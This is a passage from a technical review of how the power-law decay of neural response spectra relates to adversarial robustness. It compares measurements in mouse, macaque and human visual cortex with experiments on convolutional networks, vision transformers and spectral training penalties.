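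### Monkeys and people

The first replication in another species used far fewer neurons. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) applied cvPCA to existing recordings of 166 macaque V1 neurons responding to natural scenes. The exponent was close to 1 and never below it, even when they used only a fraction of the images. They caution that the estimate may not have converged with so few neurons. A spectrum of 166 eigenvalues covers only about two orders of magnitude in rank, a narrow range for establishing a power law, and any bias in cvPCA would affect this estimate too.

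The human data are much more extensive but coarser. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains functional MRI (fMRI) scans of eight people who each saw up to about 10,000 photographs, most of them three times. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed 12,000 to 18,000 voxels per person and found a power-law spectrum over nearly four orders of magnitude, with an exponent of about 1.6. They also measured the variance shared by pairs of people, using 766 images that everyone had seen at least twice. The spectrum of this shared variance had an exponent of about 1.5 over two orders of magnitude.

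Their estimator, cross-decomposition, is stricter than cvPCA. They learn the directions from seven eighths of the images and measure variance on the rest, so a direction counts only if it is reliable for new images as well as for repeated ones. When they shuffled the image labels, the spectrum dropped to zero on average, as it should if the method removes noise. They warn against comparing their exponent of 1.6 with the mouse exponent, because the two estimators measure different things.

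A second analysis of the same eight people shows how much the method matters. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) used cvPCA on individual brain areas, fitted ranks 10 to about 100, and found exponents close to 1 in most areas. It also started from a version of the data with extra noise removal, a step Gauthaman and colleagues had avoided because they feared it would delete weak but genuine signals. A power law fitted poorly in several higher visual areas, so α may not be a meaningful summary there.

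Comparing species fairly requires using the same method on both. *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) did this for V1, applying cross-decomposition to the original mouse recordings and to the human scans. The exponents were 1.19 for mice and 1.85 for humans, each with a standard deviation of 0.11. The mouse exponent is almost the same as the tail exponent that Pospisil and Pillow obtained with a very different method. Gauthaman and colleagues think the difference between species contradicts the idea of a universal or optimal exponent.

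| Recording | Method | Decay exponent α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, about 10,000 neurons | cvPCA, ranks 11 to 500 | 1.01 | Pospisil and Pillow |
| Same | MEME, broken power law | about 0.5 for the first ten ranks, then 1.20 | Pospisil and Pillow |
| Same | Cross-decomposition | 1.19 | Gauthaman and colleagues, 2024 |
| Macaque V1, 166 neurons | cvPCA | close to 1, not below | Kong and colleagues |
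| Human V1, fMRI | Cross-decomposition | 1.85 | Gauthaman and colleagues, 2024 |
| Human visual cortex, 12,000 to 18,000 voxels | Cross-decomposition | about 1.6 | Gauthaman and colleagues, 2025 |
| Human visual areas, fMRI | cvPCA, ranks 10 to about 100 | close to 1 in most areas | Ghosh and colleagues |

Part of the difference between mice and humans may come from the instruments. A voxel averages over neighbouring neurons, which would blur the finest patterns of activity and could steepen the spectrum. The 2024 analysis gives some support to this. The researchers measured the spatial scale of each direction's pattern across the cortex, from broad patches to fine detail. When they plotted variance against this scale instead of rank, the exponents nearly matched, at 5.27 for mice and 5.36 for humans (ignoring sign), although the mouse value was uncertain by more than 1.

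The power law also appears outside areas that specialise in vision. In the 2025 study, a frontal region that responds only weakly to images had about a tenth of the variance but a similar slope. If the slope were an adaptation for seeing smoothly, it's not obvious why it would appear there. Gauthaman and colleagues think the power law likely comes from a generic process of network self-organisation. They note that other heavy-tailed curves, such as a lognormal, might also fit their data.

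All the tail exponents in the table are around 1 or higher, so none clearly violates the theorem. But for the same brains, they range from about 1 to 1.6 or more depending on the analysis. That spread is much larger than the difference between 1.01 and 1.20, which determines whether mouse V1 is at the edge.

### Networks that predict cortical activity

Evidence for the benefits of a flatter spectrum comes from artificial networks that researchers use as models of the brain. In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) computed the effective dimensionality (another name for the participation ratio) of 568 layers from image networks, mostly ResNets. They fitted a linear regression from each layer's activations to recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area that supports object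 recognition, and tested the predictions on images left out of the fit.

Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the recordings better. The pattern held among networks compared at the same layer, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. It also appeared in human fMRI data. Many of the layers that predicted best had spectra close to 1/n. The exception was macaque V1, where Elmoznino and Bonner found no relationship between dimensionality and prediction. They suspect that the simple textures in that dataset didn't require a rich model.

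They also tested how well the networks learned new categories. Keeping the activations fixed, they averaged the activations for 50 training images from each of 50 unfamiliar kinds of object, then assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. The higher-dimensional layers did substantially better, which is the benefit the theory attributes to a flatter spectrum.

Elmoznino and Bonner note that these results don't show that the cortex itself is high-dimensional. A model with many directions is more likely to include whichever ones the brain uses, even if the brain uses only a few. Conwell and colleagues, however, compared a more varied set of networks and found no correlation between a network's dimensionality and how well it predicts visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture affects the spectrum in ways unrelated to what a network has learned, so they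 advise against comparing dimensionality across very different architectures.

### Robustness in the cortex

None of these studies tested whether a steeper spectrum makes an animal harder to fool. The mice saw ordinary photographs and simpler stimuli, and the people in the scanner had to say whether they had seen each image before. No one searched for the small change to an image that would most alter the neural response, or checked whether such a change would alter what the mice or people perceived. Kong and colleagues describe humans as "by definition, invariant to adversarial perturbations", so they assumed human robustness rather than measuring it.

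*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* comes closer, because it deals with small changes to a stimulus. It analyses recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that watched striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. It measures how well the neural activity separates tilts above 45 degrees from those below it. But the tilts were random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging change, and the mice only watched, so they made no decision that an attack could change.

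These datasets also cannot show whether α predicts differences in robustness between individuals. They include only seven mouse recordings and eight people, the exponents are similar within each species, and no one measured how easily each individual could be fooled. The argument that the visual cortex's spectrum protects it from small, well-chosen changes therefore rests on the theorem, whose condition is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness.

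## Whether robust image networks have steeper spectra

A researcher can measure an artificial network's spectrum and then attack the same network, which nobody has done in animals. Kong and colleagues did this for 40 networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. They used 26 networks with ordinary training and 14 trained for robustness. Between two networks of the same design, the robust one generally had the steeper spectrum, but across all 40, α predicted poorly which networks would withstand attack.

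All 40 were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Eleven of the 14 robust networks were trained adversarially. This method searches for a small change to an image that raises the network's error, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The other three used related methods, one of which directly penalises the slope of the error with respect to the image.

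To estimate α, Kong and colleagues showed each network 2,816 photographs, ran PCA on the activations of one layer and fitted a line to the spectrum from rank 10 to rank 999. They chose the layer whose activations best predicted the responses of their 166 macaque V1 neurons in a linear regression. They measured robustness by adversarial accuracy, the share of 50,000 images that a network classified correctly after an attack by projected gradient descent, and averaged it over three kinds of limit on the perturbation. The limits were very tight. Under one, no pixel could change by more than a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Larger perturbations would have pushed most of the networks down to chance, leaving few differences for α to predict.

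### One architecture, trained two ways

The most detailed comparison used ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, each with and without adversarial training. In both, the robust version had the larger α across the layers. The ordering was the same when α was fitted over ranks 1 to 1,000 and when the image resolution changed.

The shift was small, however, and the robust networks still had exponents well below 1. The theorem's threshold, 1 + 2/d, is above 1 for any input, so even the robust networks fall below it. Their spectra were also flatter than the cortex's, even when Kong and colleagues sampled 166 units from each network to match the number of macaque neurons.

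In a layer of ordinary width, a shift this small hardly changes the minimum slope that the theorem implies for images. Adversarial training must therefore make networks robust mostly in ways this bound doesn't cover, and the steeper spectrum could be a side effect. For example, training might change which patterns account for the variance or how later layers use them.

*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern for another pair of training methods, ordinary end-to-end training and a local learning method called GAL. The spectra followed a broken power law, like the one Pospisil and Pillow found in mice, and the second part decayed more slowly after end-to-end training. The end-to-end networks were also less robust, which the paper attributes to the flatter tail. That is consistent with the theory, but two training methods can differ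 in many ways besides the tail of the spectrum.

Training without adversarial attacks can also steepen a spectrum. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, trained image networks with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each step. More dropout generally gave a steeper spectrum, and with 20% dropout α was already close to 1. They argue that a network exposed to noise learns to spread the same information over many units, and that this redundancy concentrates the variance in fewer directions. They didn't test whether these networks resisted attacks.

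### Forty networks compared

Across all 40 networks, α and adversarial accuracy had a correlation of 0.362 (p = 0.022), so a linear fit accounts for about 13% of the variation in adversarial accuracy. Kong and colleagues chose the layers with partial least squares. When they instead used ridge regression, another standard way of fitting a linear map, the correlation fell to 0.159 (p = 0.327).

These two results are less contradictory than they look from the p-values. If we treat the networks as 40 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.06 to 0.61 for the first correlation and −0.16 to 0.45 for the second. Both are compatible with a modest positive relationship. But several networks share an architecture, so they aren't independent. A predictor is also not much use in practice if it depends on which regression was used to choose the layer.

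Two reasonable rules for choosing a layer can assign different exponents to the same network. In the network that Marshall and Kirchner examined by depth, α started just above 1, fell below 1 in the middle layers and rose above 1 again near the end.

A steeper spectrum within each pair is compatible with almost no correlation overall. Suppose there are five architectures, and adversarial training raises α by 0.05 in each and adversarial accuracy from 20% to 60%:

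| Architecture | α, ordinary training (accuracy 20%) | α, adversarial training (accuracy 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The robust version has the larger α, and so the steeper spectrum, in all five pairs, but the correlation between α and robustness across the ten networks is only 0.17. This is because α differs by up to 0.40 between architectures, while robust training raises it by only 0.05. A randomly chosen robust network would have a steeper spectrum than a randomly chosen ordinary one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If training raised α by 0.30 instead, the correlation would be 0.73.

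Adversarial accuracy can also distort comparisons between architectures, because it counts images the network misclassified before the attack as errors. A poor classifier therefore gets a low score however smooth it is, which could hide a real relationship between α and stability. Comparing two versions of one architecture reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

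Similarity to the cortex predicted adversarial accuracy much better than α did. How accurately a network's best layer predicted the macaque neurons had a correlation of 0.772 with adversarial accuracy, or 0.696 when ridge regression was used. This measure depends on which features a layer represents as well as on how variance is divided among them.

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) separates the effects of eigenvalues and eigenvectors. It takes an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and calculates how well each would predict V1 if it had the other's eigenvalues but kept its own eigenvectors. In the first half of the network, swapping the eigenvalues made a negligible difference, and the robust network's eigenvectors accounted for its better predictions. In the second half, the eigenvalues mattered too. The experiment measured how well the networks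 predict neural recordings, so it doesn't show what makes the robust one resist attacks. But it does suggest why V1 similarity could track robustness when α doesn't, since α doesn't depend on the eigenvectors.

The same paper found that a ResNet-50 with random weights had a much steeper spectrum than a trained one. The random network may well respond smoothly to images, but it can't classify them, so its adversarial accuracy would be near chance. Even if a steep spectrum did guarantee smoothness, it wouldn't guarantee high adversarial accuracy.

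### Sensitivity to fine detail

Kong and colleagues proposed that flat spectra come from tuning to fine image detail. In the mouse data, the early principal components corresponded to coarse image features and the later ones to finer features. A flatter spectrum might therefore mean that a network responds strongly to textures and edges too fine for people to notice. An attacker could then change those details without visibly changing the picture.

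They tested this with 1,000 striped patches that varied in orientation, position and spatial frequency (the number of stripes that fit across the image). For each filter in the V1-like layer, they found the frequency that produced the largest response. Many filters in both kinds of network responded most to the finest stripes, unlike neurons in macaque V1, but the robust networks had fewer such filters. A score for how closely the filters' preferred frequencies matched those of macaque V1 rose with adversarial training, from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. Across the 40 networks, the score correlated with adversarial accuracy at 0.544, higher than α did.

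If fine detail were the main cause of fragility, training a network to rely on coarser detail should make it considerably more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It started with networks from earlier research, each trained to classify images while matching human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. Matching later areas had made the networks more robust. Shao and colleagues attacked each network and measured how the successful perturbations were distributed over spatial frequency. This distribution indicates which frequencies the network relies on, because an efficient attack concentrates on those it is most sensitive to.

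Across the brain-matched networks and their controls, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with reliance on the coarsest frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image) and −0.81 with reliance on the finest band (56 to 112). The strongest correlation, 0.98, was with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which is especially important for human object recognition.

Shao and colleagues then trained networks to have these preferences. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure at every frequency outside a chosen band, so that only that band was useful for classification. The networks came to rely more on the chosen frequencies. Those trained to prefer the middle band became less robust than the baseline, even though that band had shown the 0.98 correlation. Those trained to prefer coarse frequencies became at most modestly more robust, even though their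 reliance shifted much further than that of the brain-matched networks. Training a network to prefer both bands also made it less robust.

This is strong evidence against frequency preference as the main reason brain-matched networks resist attacks. It applies less directly to Kong and colleagues' networks, which became robust through adversarial training, and Shao and colleagues didn't measure α. But the same could be true of α, because a property can change reliably when a network becomes robust, and even track robustness almost perfectly across related networks, without producing much robustness when someone induces it on its own.

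An older experiment also gave mixed results. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) removed fine structure from the training images by keeping only the largest singular values of each. This made networks more robust to attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and adversarial training worked better than simplification. The fine structure also helped networks classify images. Keeping 100 singular values left the ImageNet photographs looking identical, but a ResNet-50 trained on them was 4.3% less accurate on the originals.

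### A network built from cortical data

A network's spectrum can also come from its wiring. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022), in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, used a simulation of a patch of mouse V1 with 51,978 spiking neurons of 111 types. The neurons' positions, connections and electrical properties came from laboratory data. Chen and colleagues trained the connection strengths on five visual tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, and the model reached an average accuracy of 94%.

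They then measured its spectrum with the cross-validated method from the mouse experiment, using 2,800 natural images. The exponent was somewhat larger than the one Stringer and colleagues reported for real V1, while convolutional networks had smaller exponents. The model's spectrum was already close to the brain's before training, which suggests much of its shape came from the anatomy.

When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the digits, the convolutional networks lost accuracy at low noise levels. The V1 model stayed accurate at much higher levels, although it never matched the convolutional networks' best accuracy on clean digits. Following the theory, they linked this noise tolerance to the spectrum. But the noise was random, so the experiment doesn't test resistance to adversarial attacks.

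Chen and colleagues' control models make the connection to α doubtful even for random noise. The controls left out parts of the biology, such as the variety of neuron types or the layered arrangement with mostly local connections. They had larger exponents than the full model, so the theory predicts that they should be more robust. But removing either of these features made the model less robust, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconsistent with the theory.

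They suggest a simpler reason for the difference from convolutional networks. A neuron in the V1 model receives an average of 278 inputs, many more than a typical convolutional unit, so it can average the noise over more pixels. If each input carried independent noise of equal strength, averaging 278 of them would reduce the noise by a factor of about 17. An attacker's perturbation wouldn't average out this way, because the attacker can choose changes that all push the neuron in the same direction.

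### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut images into patches and treat the patches like tokens. They are closer to language models than convolutional networks are, so they would be a natural next place to look for Kong and colleagues' result. No one seems to have published a comparison of α in ordinary and adversarially trained vision transformers. Two related studies suggest that the relationship between α and robustness might not carry over in a simple way.

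Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that using fewer directions can make a network easier to attack. When a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and changing one affects the others. An attacker can combine many small changes, each harmless alone, whose side effects add up to a wrong answer. In a small artificial network with a separate dimension for each class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. As the researchers added classes without adding dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

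They found signs of the same mechanism in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. It also raised the correlation between the overlaps in the classification layer and the pattern of successful attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that attacks exploit the overlaps more when the representation is compressed, though not that the compressed transformers were easier to fool. Still, it gives a concrete reason why a steeper spectrum could be harmful if the network achieves it by squeezing the classes together instead of discarding irrelevant detail.

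Robustness may also depend on features that α doesn't measure. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied the few enormous activations that emerge in many networks during training. In vision transformers and a ResNet-18, robustness rose as these activations appeared, without adversarial training. They argue that a large activation keeps the network's units far from the points where they switch on or off, so a small perturbation is less likely to change how the network processes the image.

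To test this, they set the four largest activations to zero in a small vision transformer. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random activations left it at 39%. Zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy on clean images from 72% to 59%.

Fahradyan and colleagues didn't fit α, and α might not reflect this change at all. Massive activations are typically about the same for every input, and centring the data removes any that are exactly constant. Those that vary slightly can dominate the first few eigenvalues, but a fit that starts at rank 10 excludes these eigenvalues.

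### Choosing among robust networks

We can already guess a lot about a network's robustness from how it was trained. α would add to that only if it could distinguish more robust from less robust networks with similar training. Kong and colleagues' correlations don't test this, because they pool the ordinary and robust networks.

The difference between the two groups could produce the whole correlation. Suppose that training method had a correlation of 0.9 with adversarial accuracy and 0.4 with α, and that α had no further connection to accuracy. The correlation between α and accuracy would then be 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, almost exactly the published value. The 0.9 and 0.4 are invented but not extreme. Computing the correlation within each group wouldn't settle the matter, because a correlation among the 14 robust networks would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level.

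In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) ran a cleaner experiment with a different internal measure. They trained 48 small networks of one architecture on handwritten digits, three normally and each of the rest against one of three attacks at one of five strengths. They then measured how far an attack moved each network's activations, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. The attacks never moved a defended network's activations further than a normally trained network's. Among the defended networks, however, activations moved the most in those whose defence lost the least accuracy under its own attack.

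That reversal seems to come mainly from scoring each defence against a different attack. At the same nominal strength, one attack cost an ordinary network 23 percentage points of accuracy and another cost it only 5.5, so the defence against the weaker attack had an easier test. When all the networks faced the stronger attack at its highest setting, movement and accuracy agreed:

| Training | Accuracy lost under attack (percentage points) | Relative movement of activations |
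|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 0.414 |
| Against the weaker attack | 72 | 0.300 |
| Against the stronger attack | 33 | 0.206 |

So an internal measure may well rank robust networks correctly when all of them are tested the same way. But this measure has an advantage over α because it uses the attacked images.

Dimensionality can also track robustness among networks that have all had robust training, if it is measured on the right set of points. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the dimensionality of the images a classifier confidently assigns to a class, instead of the dimensionality of its activations. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network was at least 90% confident that the image belonged to the class, and repeated this many times. The participation ratio of the resulting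 images measures how many independent ways an image can vary while the network remains that confident.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, so nearly every direction in pixel space was available. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, almost all trained for robustness in some way, those with lower participation ratios tended to be more accurate under attack. The pattern also held for a set of ImageNet models, including some from two papers on robust vision transformers.

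*Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that robustness rises nearly linearly as "effective dimensionality" falls, and finds that adversarial training lowers effective dimensionality. The term here refers to a measure of model complexity, roughly the number of parameter directions that the training data determine. Elmoznino and Bonner use the same term for the participation ratio of the activations, which is a different quantity.

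Neither result can substitute for a correlation with α, because neither measure is computed from the activation spectrum. Salvatore and colleagues' measure also requires following the classifier's gradients to find images the classifier accepts, which is much of what an attack does. No one has yet shown that an exponent measured on ordinary inputs can rank image networks by robustness once their training method is known.

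## What happens when an image network's spectrum is changed in training

To learn whether the spectrum itself affects robustness, researchers have to change it rather than only compare finished networks. Nassar and colleagues penalised small image classifiers during training when their spectra strayed from 1/n, and several of the networks became harder to attack. But a penalty that didn't depend on the spectrum improved robustness more. A later study tried many exponents and usually found the most robust networks at an α of 2 or 3. Training a network towards a chosen spectrum can therefore change its robustness, but there is little evidence that the spectrum itself is responsible.

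### A penalty for straying from 1/n

For a layer with N neurons and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the penalty is

(β/N) Σ [(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)], summed over n ≥ 10

where β sets its strength and γₙ is the target for the n-th eigenvalue. The targets are proportional to 1/n and start from the layer's own tenth eigenvalue. Nassar and colleagues left the first nine eigenvalues alone because the mouse spectrum followed a power law only from about the tenth.

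The first term grows as an eigenvalue moves away from its target in either direction. The second applies only when the eigenvalue is too large, so the penalty is heavier when the spectrum decays too slowly than when it decays too fast. If the spectrum were flat from the tenth eigenvalue onwards, the hundredth would be ten times its target and would add 90 to the sum. If it decayed as 1/n² instead, the hundredth would be a tenth of its target and would add only 0.81. A conference reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues was puzzled by this asymmetry and asked whether an even faster decay might be better.

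Computing the eigenvalues exactly takes time proportional to N³, which is too slow to repeat at every training step. Nassar and colleagues therefore computed them once per epoch (a full pass through the training images) and stored the eigenvectors. At each step in between, they measured the current batch's variance along each stored eigenvector and used these variances in place of the eigenvalues. This works only if the eigenvectors barely change direction within an epoch, so they kept the learning rate very low. Each batch also needed at least as many images as the widest layer had neurons, and they used 1.5 times that number. The low learning rate was one reason they tested only on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

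They attacked every network with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They tried β values of 1, 2 and 5 and reported the best one in the main results, which slightly favours the penalty.

### One hidden layer

The simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons. With the penalty, its spectrum came close to 1/n, and the network was much more accurate than an ordinary one under both attacks, even though it had not trained on adversarial images. It was still far less robust than networks with the best defences.

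The penalty made the spectrum flatter, so the regularised network needed many more directions than the ordinary one to account for 90% of its variance. If 2,000 eigenvalues follow an exact power law, reaching 90% takes 6 directions when α = 2 and about 880 when α = 1.

If steeper spectra are safer, this network should have become easier to attack. The result is also the opposite of Kong and colleagues' finding that the robust version of a network had the steeper spectrum.

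### Deeper networks and a whitened layer

The deeper networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with three fully connected hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The theorem is about the overall map from the image to a layer and doesn't depend on the steps in between, which suggests that only the last hidden layer's spectrum should matter. Nassar and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty to that layer alone. The convolutional network became more robust, but the MLP didn't.

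Applying the penalty to every hidden layer made the MLP more robust. In the convolutional network, it helped about as much as penalising the last layer alone. The earlier layers moved towards 1/n but didn't reach it, so these experiments don't show what would happen if every layer had a 1/n spectrum.

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the MLP's second hidden layer, which gave it an almost flat spectrum, and the network became easier to attack. When they then added the penalty to the last hidden layer, that layer's spectrum had a 1/n tail, but the network stayed just as easy to attack. So α at the last hidden layer isn't enough to predict robustness, even for networks with the same architecture and training data.

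The experiment also seems to show that a flat spectrum is harmful, but a whitened layer doesn't have to make a network fragile. If the layer's activations are x, with mean μ and covariance Σ = RRᵀ, whitening replaces them with

x̃ = R⁻¹(x − μ)

Suppose the next layer would have multiplied x by a weight matrix W and added a bias b. It can get the same result from x̃ by using the weights WR and the bias b + Wμ:

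WRx̃ + b + Wμ = W(x − μ) + b + Wμ = Wx + b

The network would then give the same answer to every image, and be exactly as robust, with a flat spectrum in the middle. (This assumes that μ and R are constant. Nassar and colleagues recomputed them for every batch, which adds some noise.)

Training evidently didn't produce those weights, probably because whitening amplifies the directions with the least variance. If the spectrum was 1/n before, whitening enlarges the thousandth direction about 32 times relative to the first, so the next layer can rely on it without large weights. In that case the fragility comes from the later layers learning to use such directions, and whitening only made that easier.

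### Penalising the gradient instead

Nassar and colleagues compared their method with a penalty on sensitivity:

(0.01/B) Σ ‖∂L/∂s‖², summed over the B images in a batch

where L is the network's error and s is the image. They call this Jacobian regularisation, although it uses only the derivatives of the error and not those of every output.

The gradient penalty protected both deep networks against the two attacks better than the spectral penalty did. This isn't surprising, because gradient attacks use the same derivatives that the gradient penalty shrinks. For a small ε, the fast gradient sign method raises the error by about ε times the sum of their absolute values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so that sum is at most √784, or 28, times the length of the gradient. Shrinking the gradient therefore limits the increase in error directly, while the spectral penalty can limit it only indirectly.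 When Nassar and colleagues used random noise instead of an attack, the gap narrowed, and the convolutional network with the spectral penalty did better than the one with the gradient penalty.

The networks with the gradient penalty didn't have 1/n spectra. One reviewer of Nassar and colleagues' paper thought these networks' spectra decayed significantly faster than 1/n. Another reviewer concluded that a 1/n spectrum was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for robustness, which seems right for the deeper networks.

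A third reviewer noticed that accuracy with the gradient penalty never fell to zero, and asked for larger perturbations to check that it would. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that every classifier should fail completely if an attacker can change the image without limit, so if accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation, the attack isn't working properly.

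### Whether α = 1 is best

These results would be consistent if robustness peaked near α = 1. Kong and colleagues' networks moved towards that value from below and the shallow MNIST network from above, and both became more robust. *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness* (2024) similarly interprets the theory as implying that a power law close to the threshold best balances accuracy and robustness.

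The theorem sets only a lower limit on α, however, so it doesn't predict a peak in robustness. A very steep spectrum could reduce accuracy under attack, because it makes the responses to different images hard to tell apart. If that explains the peak, the best α should depend on how many distinctions the task requires, and it isn't obvious why sorting digits into ten classes would require an α as low as 1.

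Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tested a range of exponents. They used architectures similar to those of Nassar and colleagues and a simpler penalty,

β |α − α_target|

where α is the exponent fitted to the layer's spectrum. For the shallow network, the targets ranged from 0.6 to 5. They tested with the same two kinds of attack, at strengths that cut accuracy roughly in half.

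| Network | Best α on clean images | Best α under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | about 3 | 2 to 3 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | about 2.4 | about 2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | lower values | no clear peak |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | below 1 | about 3 |

Only the convolutional MNIST network might have a best exponent near 1. Gerum and colleagues' summary puts its best exponents there, but their detailed results show no pronounced peak under attack. On CIFAR-10, the exponents that gave the best accuracy on clean images were far from those that gave the best protection against attacks. Gerum and colleagues speculate that a network trained on one narrow task needs only a few features, whereas a brain has to handle many tasks and benefits from a flatter spectrum.

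The two studies disagree about the shallow network. Nassar and colleagues found that it became more robust as its spectrum flattened towards 1/n, while Gerum and colleagues found that it became more robust as its spectrum steepened well beyond that. The first study used sigmoid units with batch normalisation and constrained each eigenvalue from the tenth on, while the second used tanh units and constrained only the slope of a fitted line.

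Their exponents may not be comparable either. Gerum and colleagues trained the shallow network with batches of 2,500 images, barely more than its 2,000 neurons, and small batches make a spectrum look steeper than it is. If the activations were independent Gaussian noise with a flat true spectrum, a batch of that size would give eigenvalues ranging from about 0.01 to 3.6 times the true value. A network could therefore meet its target while its true spectrum was flatter than the target. This might explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

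### Training one layer at a time

Two studies from Haiping Huang's group changed how networks learn without setting a target spectrum. Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, attached a fixed random classifier to every layer and trained each layer only on its own classifier's errors. Their main network had eight layers of 200 neurons and learned to recognise MNIST digits.

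The first ten directions held more than 95% of the variance. The spectrum then dropped sharply, sometimes more than once in the deeper layers, a pattern Jiang and colleagues call a waterfall. They fitted α to those first ten directions. Nassar and colleagues' penalty excludes nearly all of them, so the two studies' exponents describe almost entirely different parts of the spectrum.

α rose with depth, from below 1 in the first layer, and the deeper layers were also more robust. As Jiang and colleagues added random noise, accuracy and α fell together. The relationship was almost perfectly linear in the first three layers, but in the deeper ones α levelled off above about 1. Under the fast gradient sign method, the relationship was no longer monotonic, and a weak attack could reduce α slightly while accuracy stayed high.

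The strong correlation under noise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues measured α on the perturbed inputs. Noise lowers accuracy and also tends to flatten the spectrum by adding variance in every direction, so accuracy and α would fall together even if α on clean images had no bearing on robustness. Jiang and colleagues also added the perturbation to each layer's own input instead of to the image, so the attack on deeper layers differed from the attack on earlier ones.

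The later study, *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trains each layer in turn and freezes it before moving on to the next. This is the GAL method, which gave a steeper tail and more robustness than end-to-end training. Besides the classification error, each layer's loss includes

|d_F/d_B − target|

where d_F is the distance between the layer's responses to images of different classes and d_B is the distance between its responses to images of the same class. The target is slightly above 1.

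In the end-to-end networks, the first part of the broken power law became steeper from layer to layer, so fitting a single exponent to the whole spectrum could hide their flatter tail.

The spacing of the classes may also produce both the steeper tail and the robustness, without either causing the other. GAL controls how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class. With wider separation, an attacker has to move an example further to reach another class. Reducing the spread within classes could remove variance from the later directions, which would steepen the tail.

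### Limiting the weights

A network can also become more robust through training that doesn't set α at all. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, started from a lower bound on Δ, the size of the smallest change to an image x that makes the network misclassify it:

Δ ≥ cos θ × ‖Φ(x)‖ / max ‖∇Φ‖

Φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and θ is the angle between it and the direction that separates the correct class from the wrong one. ∇Φ is the Jacobian of those activations with respect to the image, and the maximum is over images near x. If the rest of the formula stays the same, a smaller Jacobian guarantees that the attacker must change the image more.

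The maximum takes a lot of computation to find, so Yang and colleagues penalised the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix. With standard activation functions, the product of these values limits how much the layers can stretch a perturbation. Three layers whose largest singular values are all 2 can stretch it to at most 8 times its original size. If those values fall to 1.5, the limit falls to about 3.4 times.

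Their attack uses only the network's answers, so misleading gradients can't explain the results. On MNIST, the penalty made the average successful perturbation larger and slightly lowered accuracy. The gain in robustness remained after they discarded the final layer and trained a new one. The clearest result came from networks trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. All reached 96% accuracy, but those trained with the penalty on ImageNet were much more robust. Adding the penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced robustness.

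This penalty affects the scale of a network's responses, which α doesn't measure. Halving every activation halves the Jacobian but leaves α unchanged, so a network can become less sensitive without its spectrum becoming steeper or flatter. Yang and colleagues note that the final layer could undo the halving by doubling its weights.

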